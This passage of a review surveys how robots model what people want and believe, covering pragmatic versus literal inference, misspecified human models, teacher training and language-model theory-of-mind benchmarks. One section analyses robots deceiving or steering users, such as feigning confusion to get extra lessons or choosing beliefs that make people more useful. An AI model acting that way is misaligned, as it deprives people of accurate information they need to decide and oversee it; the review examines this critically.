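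The learner uses the I-POMDP only to track nested beliefs. It does not solve the planning problem, which would require comparing long sequences of statements and the teacher's possible replies to each. This makes the method computationally feasible, but the learner cannot choose a statement based on its possible effects several turns later.

### What the teachers did

Callaghan and colleagues tested the learner in person with 35 people and analysed data from 30. Each person taught three learners, in varying order, and earned up to an extra dollar for stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule. One learner had second-order theory of mind, and the other two could make only confidence statements. One made two statements at a time whenever the second-order model would have detected a false belief, and the other did so at random. These two controlled for any benefit that came just from hearing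 two statements instead of one.

The main measure was how much each card taught the learner, as a share of what the best available card would have taught it. After two statements, people's next cards were more informative with the second-order learner than with either of the others. One of those others spoke at the same kind of moment as the second-order learner and differed only in what it said, so addressing the teacher's apparent intention seems to help.

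The evidence on timing is weaker. After single statements, people taught better with the two learners that used the detector than with the one that used random timing. Callaghan and colleagues credit the timing, but these two learners made single statements when the detector had found nothing wrong, so people may already have been teaching well at those moments.

People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the other two. They also needed somewhat fewer cards with it than with the learner that had the same timing, although the difference across all three learners was only marginally significant. Session time and people's confidence that the learner had understood did not improve significantly. Many participants said the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

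Better cards did not save much time, perhaps because the task was so easy that most people found a workable strategy with any learner. There are far more ways to misunderstand a robot in a kitchen, but the learner would also have to track many more rules and biases.

### Telling the user what the robot has learned

A simpler approach is for the robot to explain itself all the time, not just when it detects a false belief. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a game in which a person commands three robot scouts on an unknown map. The scouts have to reach a destination while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters. In every round, each scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

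The scouts interpret her answers in two stages. The first assumes that she accepts routes that serve her goals, which makes it the same kind of inference as a literal robot's. It produces a change g(m) in the scouts' estimate of her priorities θ, where m is her set of three answers. The second stage assumes that she knows how the first one works and picks the answers that will bring the estimate closest to the truth. The full update is

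new θ = old θ + η × g(m) + 2β₂η² × (g(m) − average g)

The average covers all eight sets of answers she could have given, each weighted by how likely she was to give it. The parameter η sets how fast the scouts learn, and β₂ sets how carefully they think she teaches. The last term makes the scouts pragmatic by giving extra weight to whatever distinguishes her answers from the alternatives. When β₂ = 0, only the literal update remains.

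Yuan and colleagues used this same algorithm for all participants and varied what the scouts told them. One group saw only the proposed routes. A second also read a brief reason for each route, for example that it was among the fastest. A third saw the routes, the brief reasons and a full explanation, which included what the scouts were willing to sacrifice. The analysis covered 135 people, 45 in each group.

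By the end, the scouts had correctly ordered about 60% of the pairs of goals for people who saw only routes, 70% for those given brief reasons and 75% for those given full explanations. Explanations therefore helped the robots learn, presumably because people who understood the robots gave better answers. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. The experiment cannot show whether the pragmatic term helped, because the robots used it with every group.

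Yuan and colleagues also asked people what they thought the scouts had learned about their priorities. People who saw only routes were no better at this at the end than at the beginning, which is a problem for models like Li and colleagues', in which the human works out the robot's belief by watching what it does. Both kinds of explanation improved people's estimates, and full explanations did so more. Games with full explanations took longer, though, at about 32 minutes instead of 21 to 23.

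People can judge a robot's overall progress just by watching it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people clips of simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning to clean a room and to push medication across a table. The participants' ratings of how much the robots had learned followed the robots' actual progress. These participants could judge by how well the robots did the task, whereas Yuan and colleagues' participants had to estimate the priorities behind the scouts' routes.

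They were less reliable about what went on inside the robots. Hilpert and colleagues sorted their comments into ideas about the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. People readily attributed reasoning and deliberate strategy to the robots, including one that was learning by trial and error. In an earlier set of nine interviews, someone thought a program was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. A teacher who believed this might not teach the robot to be careful.

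### Questions that reveal as well as ask

A robot's questions can also mislead people about what it knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows the user two movements and asks which she prefers. The most informative pair might be a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that leaves them scattered. Her answer will tell the robot how high to carry the dishes, but she will also think that it hasn't learned to stack them.

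Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. If the options in a question differ in height, the user infers that the robot is probably unsure about height, and if they all end in a neat stack, she infers that it probably knows about stacking. In their model, z describes the behaviour the robot has learned and how unsure it is about each part. The user's belief in a given z decreases as the squared distance between z and the average and spread of the options she sees increases.

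A purely revealing question can be useless to the robot. It might show one movement that starts low and ends high and another that does the opposite, with neat stacks in both. The user can see that only height is in doubt, but the two movements have the same average height, so her choice says nothing about which height she prefers. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question that maximises

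information gained about θ + λ × user's belief in z*

where z* is what the robot has really learned, and λ sets how much the robot cares about being understood. Early on, the first term tends to dominate because the robot has a lot to learn. As it becomes surer of θ, further answers tell it less, and its questions serve more and more to show what it has learned.

In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three revealing questions and correctly judged which preferences the robot was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues report that, in simulations and in-person studies, robots using the combined formula learned as quickly as robots that asked purely informative questions, and also showed people what they had learned. Purely informative questions revealed no more to people about the robot's learning than random questions did.

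Yuan and colleagues' scouts make a similar compromise without a formula. They always propose the routes they currently think best, even when another proposal would be more informative. If all three scouts ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about those devices can immediately see what they got wrong.

### Learning how a particular person reasons

Callaghan and colleagues' detector estimates, during a lesson, how much one teacher relies on a heuristic. The same method can estimate how reliably someone acts. Instead of fixing β, the robot keeps a joint belief about β and the goal:

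P(θ, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ, β) × P(θ) × P(β)

In the kitchen with coffee on the left and tea on the right, suppose the robot starts out thinking β is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If the person takes three steps to the left, the robot becomes 99% sure that she wants coffee and 70% sure that her β is 5. If she goes left, left and then right, it becomes 74% sure that she wants coffee and 97% sure that her β is 1. One wrong turn is enough to stop the robot from relying too heavily on her next step. A robot that had fixed β at 5 would still be 99.3% sure of coffee after the same steps.

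A low estimate of β can have causes other than carelessness. A person may have turned right to show the robot where the tea is, or because she wrongly thought the robot was blocking her way. The robot can tell these explanations apart only if it can model both a person who is teaching it and a person who has false beliefs about it.

The robot can estimate how strategic someone is in the same way, ideally when it already knows her goal. In the example of the grass and the pavement, when the grass is allowed, a literal walker crosses it half the time and a pedagogic walker three-quarters of the time. If the robot knows that the grass is allowed and sees someone cross it on all four walks, its belief that she is pedagogic rises from 50% to 84%. If it doesn't know whether the grass is allowed, it learns much less about her from four walks on the pavement, because anyone would stay on the pavement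 if the grass were forbidden.

Cooper and colleagues found that people's depth of reasoning is inconsistent, so the robot should leave some probability on the other types of person and keep updating its estimate as the task changes. Even then, a better model of a person does not always lead to better inferences about what she wants.

### Correcting beliefs and steering them

A robot that can predict how its actions will change someone's beliefs can use that ability to mislead her. Brooks and Szafir cite work from 2014 in which Gray and Breazeal used a second-order model to plan how to fool a human competitor. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework lets one agent change another's beliefs only through what the other observes. This still allows deception, since an agent can make misleading gestures.

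Cooperative robots can have reasons to deceive too. Woodward and Wood suggest that a robot might raise its eyebrows because looking unsure would lead the teacher to explain more. In their early experiments, they rewarded a robot for becoming more certain. Such a robot would have a reason to look confused when it wasn't, if that led the teacher to give it another lesson.

A robot that shares the person's reward can still have a reason to mislead her about what it knows. Suppose it is 90% sure which drink she wants, and the right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Another demonstration would make it 99% sure and would take time worth 0.05 to her. If she would stop teaching once she heard the robot was 90% sure, it can pretend to be 50% sure, get the demonstration and leave her 0.04 better off on average. But if her time is worth twice as much as the robot thinks, the deception leaves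 her 0.01 worse off on average, and she has no way of knowing. If the robot instead says that it is 90% sure and that another demonstration would help, she can decide whether the demonstration is worth her time.

In Habibian and colleagues' formula, the robot corrects the user by trying to increase her belief in z*, which is what it has actually learned. If a designer replaced z* with whatever belief would make her behave most helpfully, nearly the same calculation would produce a robot that steers her, misleading her whenever a false belief would be more useful.

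Even a robot that aims at the truth can steer someone by choosing which truths to mention. The brief reasons in Yuan and colleagues' game were accurate, but they gave only the advantages of each route. The robot scouts learned about as well with these as with full explanations, but people had a less accurate idea of what the scouts had learned. A designer who cared only about the scouts' learning would have had no reason to include the disadvantages.

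Callaghan and colleagues describe their understanding statements as a way to "nudge" teachers, and note that people taught the second-order learner better without necessarily being aware of it. The statements still look more like correction than steering. They report what the learner believes and would work just as well on a teacher who knew why the learner had chosen them, whereas feigned confusion stops working once the teacher knows about it.

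A robot could also change what a person wants, and the models in this field are poor at detecting this because they usually assume that θ stays the same while the robot learns it. If a robot keeps offering tea because tea is easier to make, and its owner gradually comes to prefer tea, the robot will treat her new choices as evidence that she wanted tea all along.

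## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Every model of a person rests on assumptions that can be wrong, such as that an owner's acquired taste for tea is lifelong. A recursive model needs more assumptions because it also describes what the person thinks about the robot. Researchers have most closely examined the assumption that the person is teaching. In the example of the grass and the pavement, a pragmatic robot becomes too confident when it watches a literal walker, and a literal robot isn't confident enough if the walker is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse.

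### A ranking of four pairs

Their argument covers any game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff. This can be the reward from a task or the accuracy of the robot's guess about θ. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, H₁ is the pedagogic human and R₁ is the pragmatic robot. The argument has two premises:

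1. Each robot is the best response to the human it expects, so no robot does better than R₀ with H₀, or better than R₁ with H₁.
2. When the robot is literal, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human.

The second premise is deliberately weak. The pedagogic human can make any number of mistakes, as long as her teaching doesn't leave the pair worse off than if she had ignored the robot. Together, the premises give a ranking:

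U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second by the second premise, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human, which is the worst of the four pairings. The literal robot still benefits from clearer demonstrations, even though it doesn't interpret them as teaching. The pragmatic robot mistakes ordinary choices for deliberate teaching and draws conclusions that they don't support. The same proof works at deeper levels of recursion, so a robot that assumes one more level than the person uses always runs this risk.

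To illustrate the ranking with numbers, suppose that half of all lawns are open to walkers. Crossing the grass saves the robot ten minutes if it is allowed and is as bad as losing four minutes if it isn't. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot is 2/3 sure that the grass is forbidden, but it still crosses because its expected gain is 10/3 − 8/3 = 2/3 of a minute. The pragmatic robot is 4/5 sure and stays on the pavement. Both robots cross if they have seen the person on the grass.

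| Person | Robot | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 3.75 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 3 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2.5 |

The numbers follow the ranking, but the ranking doesn't determine which robot to build, because a designer usually can't choose the person who will use it. Switching from the literal robot to the pragmatic one gains 0.75 minutes if the person is pedagogic and loses 0.5 if the person is literal, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice here if more than 40% of people are pedagogic. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case, at 3 minutes instead of 2.5, which is a good reason to choose it when nobody knows how many people are pedagogic.

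### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, half of whom were teaching. A literal robot and a pragmatic robot each used the demonstrations to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. Both used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people best.

With simulated people who behaved exactly as the models assume, the pragmatic robot learned more from teachers than the literal robot did. With real people who were teaching, it had no such advantage. It did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with real people who were just playing than the literal robot did with real people who were teaching.

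The likely cause is that real teachers differ from the modelled one. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30% of the supposed teachers behaved literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

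People may also switch between teaching and playing from one step to the next. Milli and Dragan modelled this with a mixture:

P(action) = α × P_pedagogic(action) + (1 − α) × P_literal(action)

An equal mix of the two models (α = 0.5) best fitted the teachers as a group, though individuals varied a lot. Even mixes with only 1% of one model (α = 0.01 or α = 0.99) fitted far better than either model alone. This is probably because each model assigns almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and a small share of the other model is enough to correct that.

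These mixtures don't fully explain the result. At 90% accuracy, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan then gave the pragmatic robot the mixture as its model of the teacher. The mixture described how people teach much better than the robot's previous model did, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences about what they were teaching.

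### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example that has two goals, three actions and nine observations. In kitchen terms, suppose a robot has records of nine mornings and knows which drink the person wanted on each. It compares two models of her behaviour:

| | Starts coffee machine | Fills kettle | Takes teabag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted coffee (3 mornings) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
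| Wanted tea (6 mornings) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if she wants coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she wants tea | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants tea | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly. It gives the nine actions a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2 gives them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, a quarter as much.

Now suppose the robot has to infer the drink from the action, starting each morning from even odds. The coffee machine and the teabag settle the matter under either model, so only the three kettle mornings count. Model 1 leaves the robot at 1/2 each time, so it gives the true drinks a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under Model 2, the kettle makes the robot 2/3 sure of tea. That is right on two of the mornings and wrong on one, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. The worse predictor is better at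 inferring the goal. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the comparison, but the data it lists give 4/27.)

Model 2 does better here by luck. The person wanted tea on two-thirds of the mornings, but the robot always started from even odds. Model 2 overestimates how often tea drinkers fill the kettle, which happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the robot had started with a 2/3 probability of tea, Model 1 would have scored 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. An exactly correct model with a correct prior always gives the best inferences on average, but no robot has either for real people. When two models are both imperfect, the one that predicts actions better can be worse at inferring goals. A model can gain predictive accuracy from details such as how fast people walk, but inference depends only on how an action's probability differs from one goal to another.

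Milli and Dragan consider fitting models directly for how well they infer goals. They note that this is much harder to compute because every evaluation sums over all possible goals.

### How much a small error matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more hopeful, though it begins with a discouraging theorem. When actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, there is always a possible human who differs only slightly from the robot's model, by any amount we choose, but leads the robot to a badly wrong θ, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But this human is contrived, since her behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe.

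Hong and colleagues then add a smoothness condition. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive to someone as a reward rises, it must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

Here the model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the person's real choices with the modelled ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ.

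Hong and colleagues tested the effect of wrong human models with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gradually changed the robot's model of the players from a near-perfect pilot to this network. As the model became more realistic, the robot's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved.

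A better model of people should usually help. But the network that stood in for the real human pooled all ten players, so the test couldn't show the effect of differences between individuals, which were one reason the pragmatic robot did worse. The players also weren't teaching anyone. The theorem is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example, because a shrinking upper limit on the error doesn't guarantee that every improvement to the model reduces the error itself.

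Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard model before the robot infers the reward incorrectly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires the smoothness condition and data that single out one θ, and a designer can't easily check either for real users. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate errors in the model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

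### Whether the person teaches, and whether the robot expects it

Milli and Dragan's robots only watched. Malik and colleagues studied mismatches in their cooking game, where the robot also has to act. They simulated four kinds of people and trained a robot to expect each kind, then tried every combination with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right dish:

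| Simulated person | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect literal person | Robot expects a noisy literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect literal person | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy literal person | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Success depended mainly on the person. Averaged over the four robots, it ranged from 94% with a perfect teacher to 41% with a noisy literal person. Averaged over the four people, three of the robots were within half a percentage point of each other at about 76%, and the fourth averaged 66%. The robot that expected a perfect literal person matched the two pragmatic robots when working with teachers, but the one that expected a noisy literal person did worse, perhaps because it treated some of the teachers' signals as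 mistakes.

The bottom row shows how much less often robots succeed when they wrongly expect to be taught. With a noisy literal person, the pragmatic robots succeeded 36–41% of the time, while the robot with the right model succeeded 48% of the time. In the row above, a pragmatic robot did slightly better than the robot with the right model. An exact best response can't do worse on average, so this difference is probably due to chance. Malik and colleagues found the same overall pattern with a wider range of simulated people, including some who liked waiting for its own sake.

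They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots on a screen. In each game, the person and the robot had two turns, too few for the person to finish the dish alone. The experimenters described one robot as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. Difficulty ranged from two possible recipes to five, and each person played once with each robot at each level.

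Across all games, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes. The pragmatic one was clearly better with five, but that result comes from just 12 games with each robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, though its description as a student may have influenced them.

Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If most people do this, a robot has good reason to expect teaching, at least in a game this short. But ten of the participants had technical backgrounds, and all of them knew which robot expected teaching. The pilot therefore can't show how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who doesn't know what it expects.

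The pilot and coloured-tile studies favour different robots, which may be because their tasks differ. A cook with two turns and a few ingredients has few ways to teach, so she will often make the choice that the robot's model predicts. Someone who can move around a grid for as long as she likes can teach in many ways, and the pragmatic robot's model covers only some of them.

### More control, for those who know how to use it

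Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to a person's actions than a literal robot does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. They also expect pragmatic robots to be less overconfident than literal ones.

The block game supports the point about control. Suppose a quarter of people want shape A and the rest want shape B, and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds B, so it satisfies only the 75% of people who want B. The pragmatic robot builds A after a side placement and B after a top placement, so everyone who knows this code gets the right shape.

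Literal people don't know the code, and half of those who want B start at the side and get A. With literal people, the pragmatic robot succeeds only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the literal robot. On average, the pragmatic robot does better only if more than a third of people teach.

The reply therefore doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's objection, which concerns how well the person and robot do together when the person isn't teaching. A robot that responds more strongly to signals also responds more strongly to accidental ones. Lazarski and Fisac show that a person could get what she wants from a pragmatic robot. Whether she would depends on how well she understands the robot's interpretation of her actions, and they did not test this with people. Their argument is strongest when being stuck with the wrong outcome is much worse than an occasional misunderstanding, and when the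 person can see what the robot has understood in time to try again.

### Goals and biases from the same behaviour

A robot can't avoid these problems just by watching people to learn how they reason as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

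Suppose someone makes coffee every morning. She may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may also hate coffee and be so bad at planning that she always does the opposite of what she wants. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because

exp(β × Q) = exp((−β) × (−Q))

A person with a negative β and reversed preferences behaves exactly like the ordinary person. Robots that estimate β along with the goal avoid this ambiguity only because their designers rule out negative values. The designers are assuming that people tend to choose what they like, which is sensible, but no observation of behaviour could confirm it.

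More data about a person's behavior doesn't settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Any reward function is still consistent with that behavior unless the robot also assumes something about the planner, which is how the person turns a reward function into actions. Without such an assumption, whatever the robot does, it could lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible robot would.

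When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, several absurd explanations of a person's behavior are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that she wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that her only wish at each moment is to do exactly what she does. The explanation that reverses her real preferences is hardly longer than the true one, since it only adds two minus signs.

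The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they present the claim as a conjecture. They do prove their results about the absurd explanations, assuming that length is measured in a reasonable programming language.

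People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and that designers will have to build such assumptions into robots. Recursive models still need these assumptions. They add another kind of planner, one that takes the robot's beliefs into account, which gives the robot more ways to explain the same behaviour. Even a robot that hears "I want coffee" has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

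### When the true goal is not on the list

Even with the right assumptions about planning, a robot can only infer goals that it can represent. A robot using Bayes' rule compares the goals on its list only with one another, so it can become confident in a goal that explains the person's action poorly. If one goal gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the only other goal gives it 1 in 10,000, a robot that starts from even odds becomes 91% sure of the first, even though such low probabilities may mean that the person wants something else.

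*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) jointly estimates the person's goal and β, which measures how reliably she acts toward it, to detect when the robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. If she looks careless under every goal on the list, her real goal may be missing from it.

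In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying near the table and keeping away from a laptop. When the participants steered around the laptop, the robot inferred the right concern with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a concern the robot could not represent, it inferred a low β for every goal.

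The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that the person was worried about the laptop. The robot could also be too doubtful. Its measure of distance from the table gave the best score to lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked careless to the robot. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot worked out what people wanted.

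Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot updates its goal by

new θ = old θ − α × P(the push concerns something on the list) × (change in features)

The features are what the robot can measure, such as distance from the table, and α sets how fast it learns. A standard method leaves out the probability, so it learns from every push. In a study with another 12 people, participants sometimes had to turn the cup upright for a robot whose features did not include the cup's angle. The standard robot treated their pushes as evidence about distance from the table and began to carry the cup at the wrong height. The robot that estimated β did significantly better in such cases, and no worse when its features did cover the correction. Participants also noticed that it learned fewer things they had not meant to teach.

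This makes the robot more cautious, but it still doesn't know what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act. A person who walks in loops over safe tiles to teach a literal robot could produce the same low β as someone with an unknown goal, and the robot would ignore the lesson. Longer lists of goals make a missing goal harder to detect, because some wrong goal will usually fit a single demonstration well.

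Once a robot knows that something is missing, it can ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that explains what it doesn't understand so that people can demonstrate that specifically. In its user study, people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee when the robot didn't properly understand one concern, such as staying away from people. The robot needs some way to describe the gap, which is harder when its designers never thought of the missing concern.

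### People who are still finding out

In an assistance game, the human knows her own preferences, θ, from the beginning. A real person may not. Someone who has just moved to a new country, for example, may not know which local drinks she likes. She makes her first choices to find out, so a robot that interprets them as preferences, or as attempts to teach it her preferences, will be wrong.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses what a robot can infer from watching a person who is still learning what she likes. She knows how much she enjoys each choice, but the robot sees only what she chooses. In one version, the robot assumes only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss relative to always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The robot can then learn what she likes best. In the simplest setting, it only has to predict that she prefers whatever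 she chose last, and its total loss is at most one unit more than hers.

The robot can't learn the rest of a person's preferences once she settles on a favorite. If she settles on coffee, she stops choosing tea whether she finds it almost as good or undrinkable, so the robot won't know whether to offer her tea when the coffee runs out. The paper proves that no method can learn these remaining preferences for every no-regret learner.

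The robot can learn more if the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, because she then still sometimes chooses the other options. If she ends up choosing coffee 73% of the time and tea 27%, and β is 1, the robot can calculate that coffee is worth one unit more to her than tea. The paper proves that estimates based on such frequencies improve as she learns. But the robot has to know β, since someone with a β of 2 and half as strong a preference would choose coffee and tea equally often as she does. The analysis also assumes that she has a fixed θ to discover, which leaves out people whose tastes form as they choose.

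### Changing the person instead of the model

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, and think simpler robots may be better for this reason. A person can predict what a literal robot will learn by asking what her action would mean if nobody were watching. To predict what a pragmatic robot will learn, she also has to know what it expects from a teacher. Malik and colleagues' simulations suggest that helping people teach could bring large gains. Replacing a literal person with a teacher raised the average success rate by 24 percentage points if the person was perfectly rational and by 51 if she was noisy, while the success rates of the best and worst robots differed by only 10 points.

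Training can improve how people teach. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), guidance based on optimal teaching helped novices improve the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they had practised and by 70% on skills they had not. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), people demonstrated movements with augmented-reality guidance, then without it. In a study with 20 novices, robots that learned from trained people had success rates 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks and 55 points higher at a longer task than robots that learned from untrained people.

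Untrained people may not notice that they are teaching badly. In the 2026 paper's simulations, every demonstration completed the task, but variations in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the robot's later success by 70 points on average. However, these robots were learning how to perform a movement, not what a person wants. Nobody has yet shown gains of this size for preferences, where there may be no correct demonstration to train people to give.

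*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to value learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of clips, so it needs a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward, while another assumes that they prefer the one with the better decisions.

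The two models of how people choose can disagree. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose people compare two clips, one of a car picking up a coin while driving away from the goal and another of a car driving straight towards the goal without reaching it. The first clip has the higher total, but the second shows better driving. A system with the wrong model of how people choose will draw the wrong conclusion from their answer.

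Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to make people's choices fit the model. Showing participants the relevant totals worked well but requires already knowing the reward function. Training them to use a particular model also worked well, and rewording the question helped only in some cases. On a new task, participants trained on one of the models no longer followed it, possibly because the training had tired them out.

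These methods are meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is easier to check in a game with known rewards than in someone's home, where the true θ is unknown. Training people also doesn't help if the robot can't represent their goal. In Bobu and colleagues' study, however well someone learns to correct the arm, she can't teach it to keep the cup upright until it can represent the cup's angle.

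## Getting the same reasoning from language models, or doing without it

Large language models can describe almost anything a person might want or believe, including concerns that a robot's designers never listed. A robot could therefore ask a language model about its user instead of relying on a hand-built model of her. It could also use the language model to build an explicit model of her when it needs one, or use learned models that avoid most of the nested inference.

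### Asking a language model directly

The simplest design is to give a language model a description of what has happened and ask what someone believes or wants. Researchers usually test this with short stories, and they define a question's order as the number of people whose beliefs are nested in it. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is fourth-order. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this count can mislead. If all four people saw where the cake went and saw each other watching, the answer is just where the cake is.

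They therefore look for the event that settles each layer of the question. One event settles where Amy thinks the cake is, another may settle where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. A fourth-order question tests four layers only if a different event settles each one. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a 2023 benchmark, meet this condition.

You and colleagues wrote a new benchmark in which every main question passes. In October 2026 they reported results for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

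| Order of question | GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | Average of four models, direct answer | Average of four models, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 73.5% | 90.3% |
| Second | 62.0% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| Third | 58.5% | 43.6% | 49.8% |
| Fourth | 32.5% | 20.0% | 39.3% |
| Fifth | 36.0% | 21.9% | 34.8% |

The direct answers cover stories and dialogues, while the last column covers only stories. When the researchers turned on the models' extended thinking, the average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, so direct answers greatly understate what these models can work out. In a small pilot, human participants who could not reread the stories also struggled, getting about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right.

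A household robot will rarely need the fourth order. Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner, which tracked what its teacher thought it knew, needed only the second. But even at the second order, direct answers were wrong more than half the time on average. In an error analysis of two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, You and colleagues found that many wrong answers were correct answers to a shallower question. A robot with this fault might try to work out where its user thinks the robot believes the coffee is, and instead work out where she believes it is. The robot would then miss that she is wrong about what it knows.

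### Answering questions and acting on the answers

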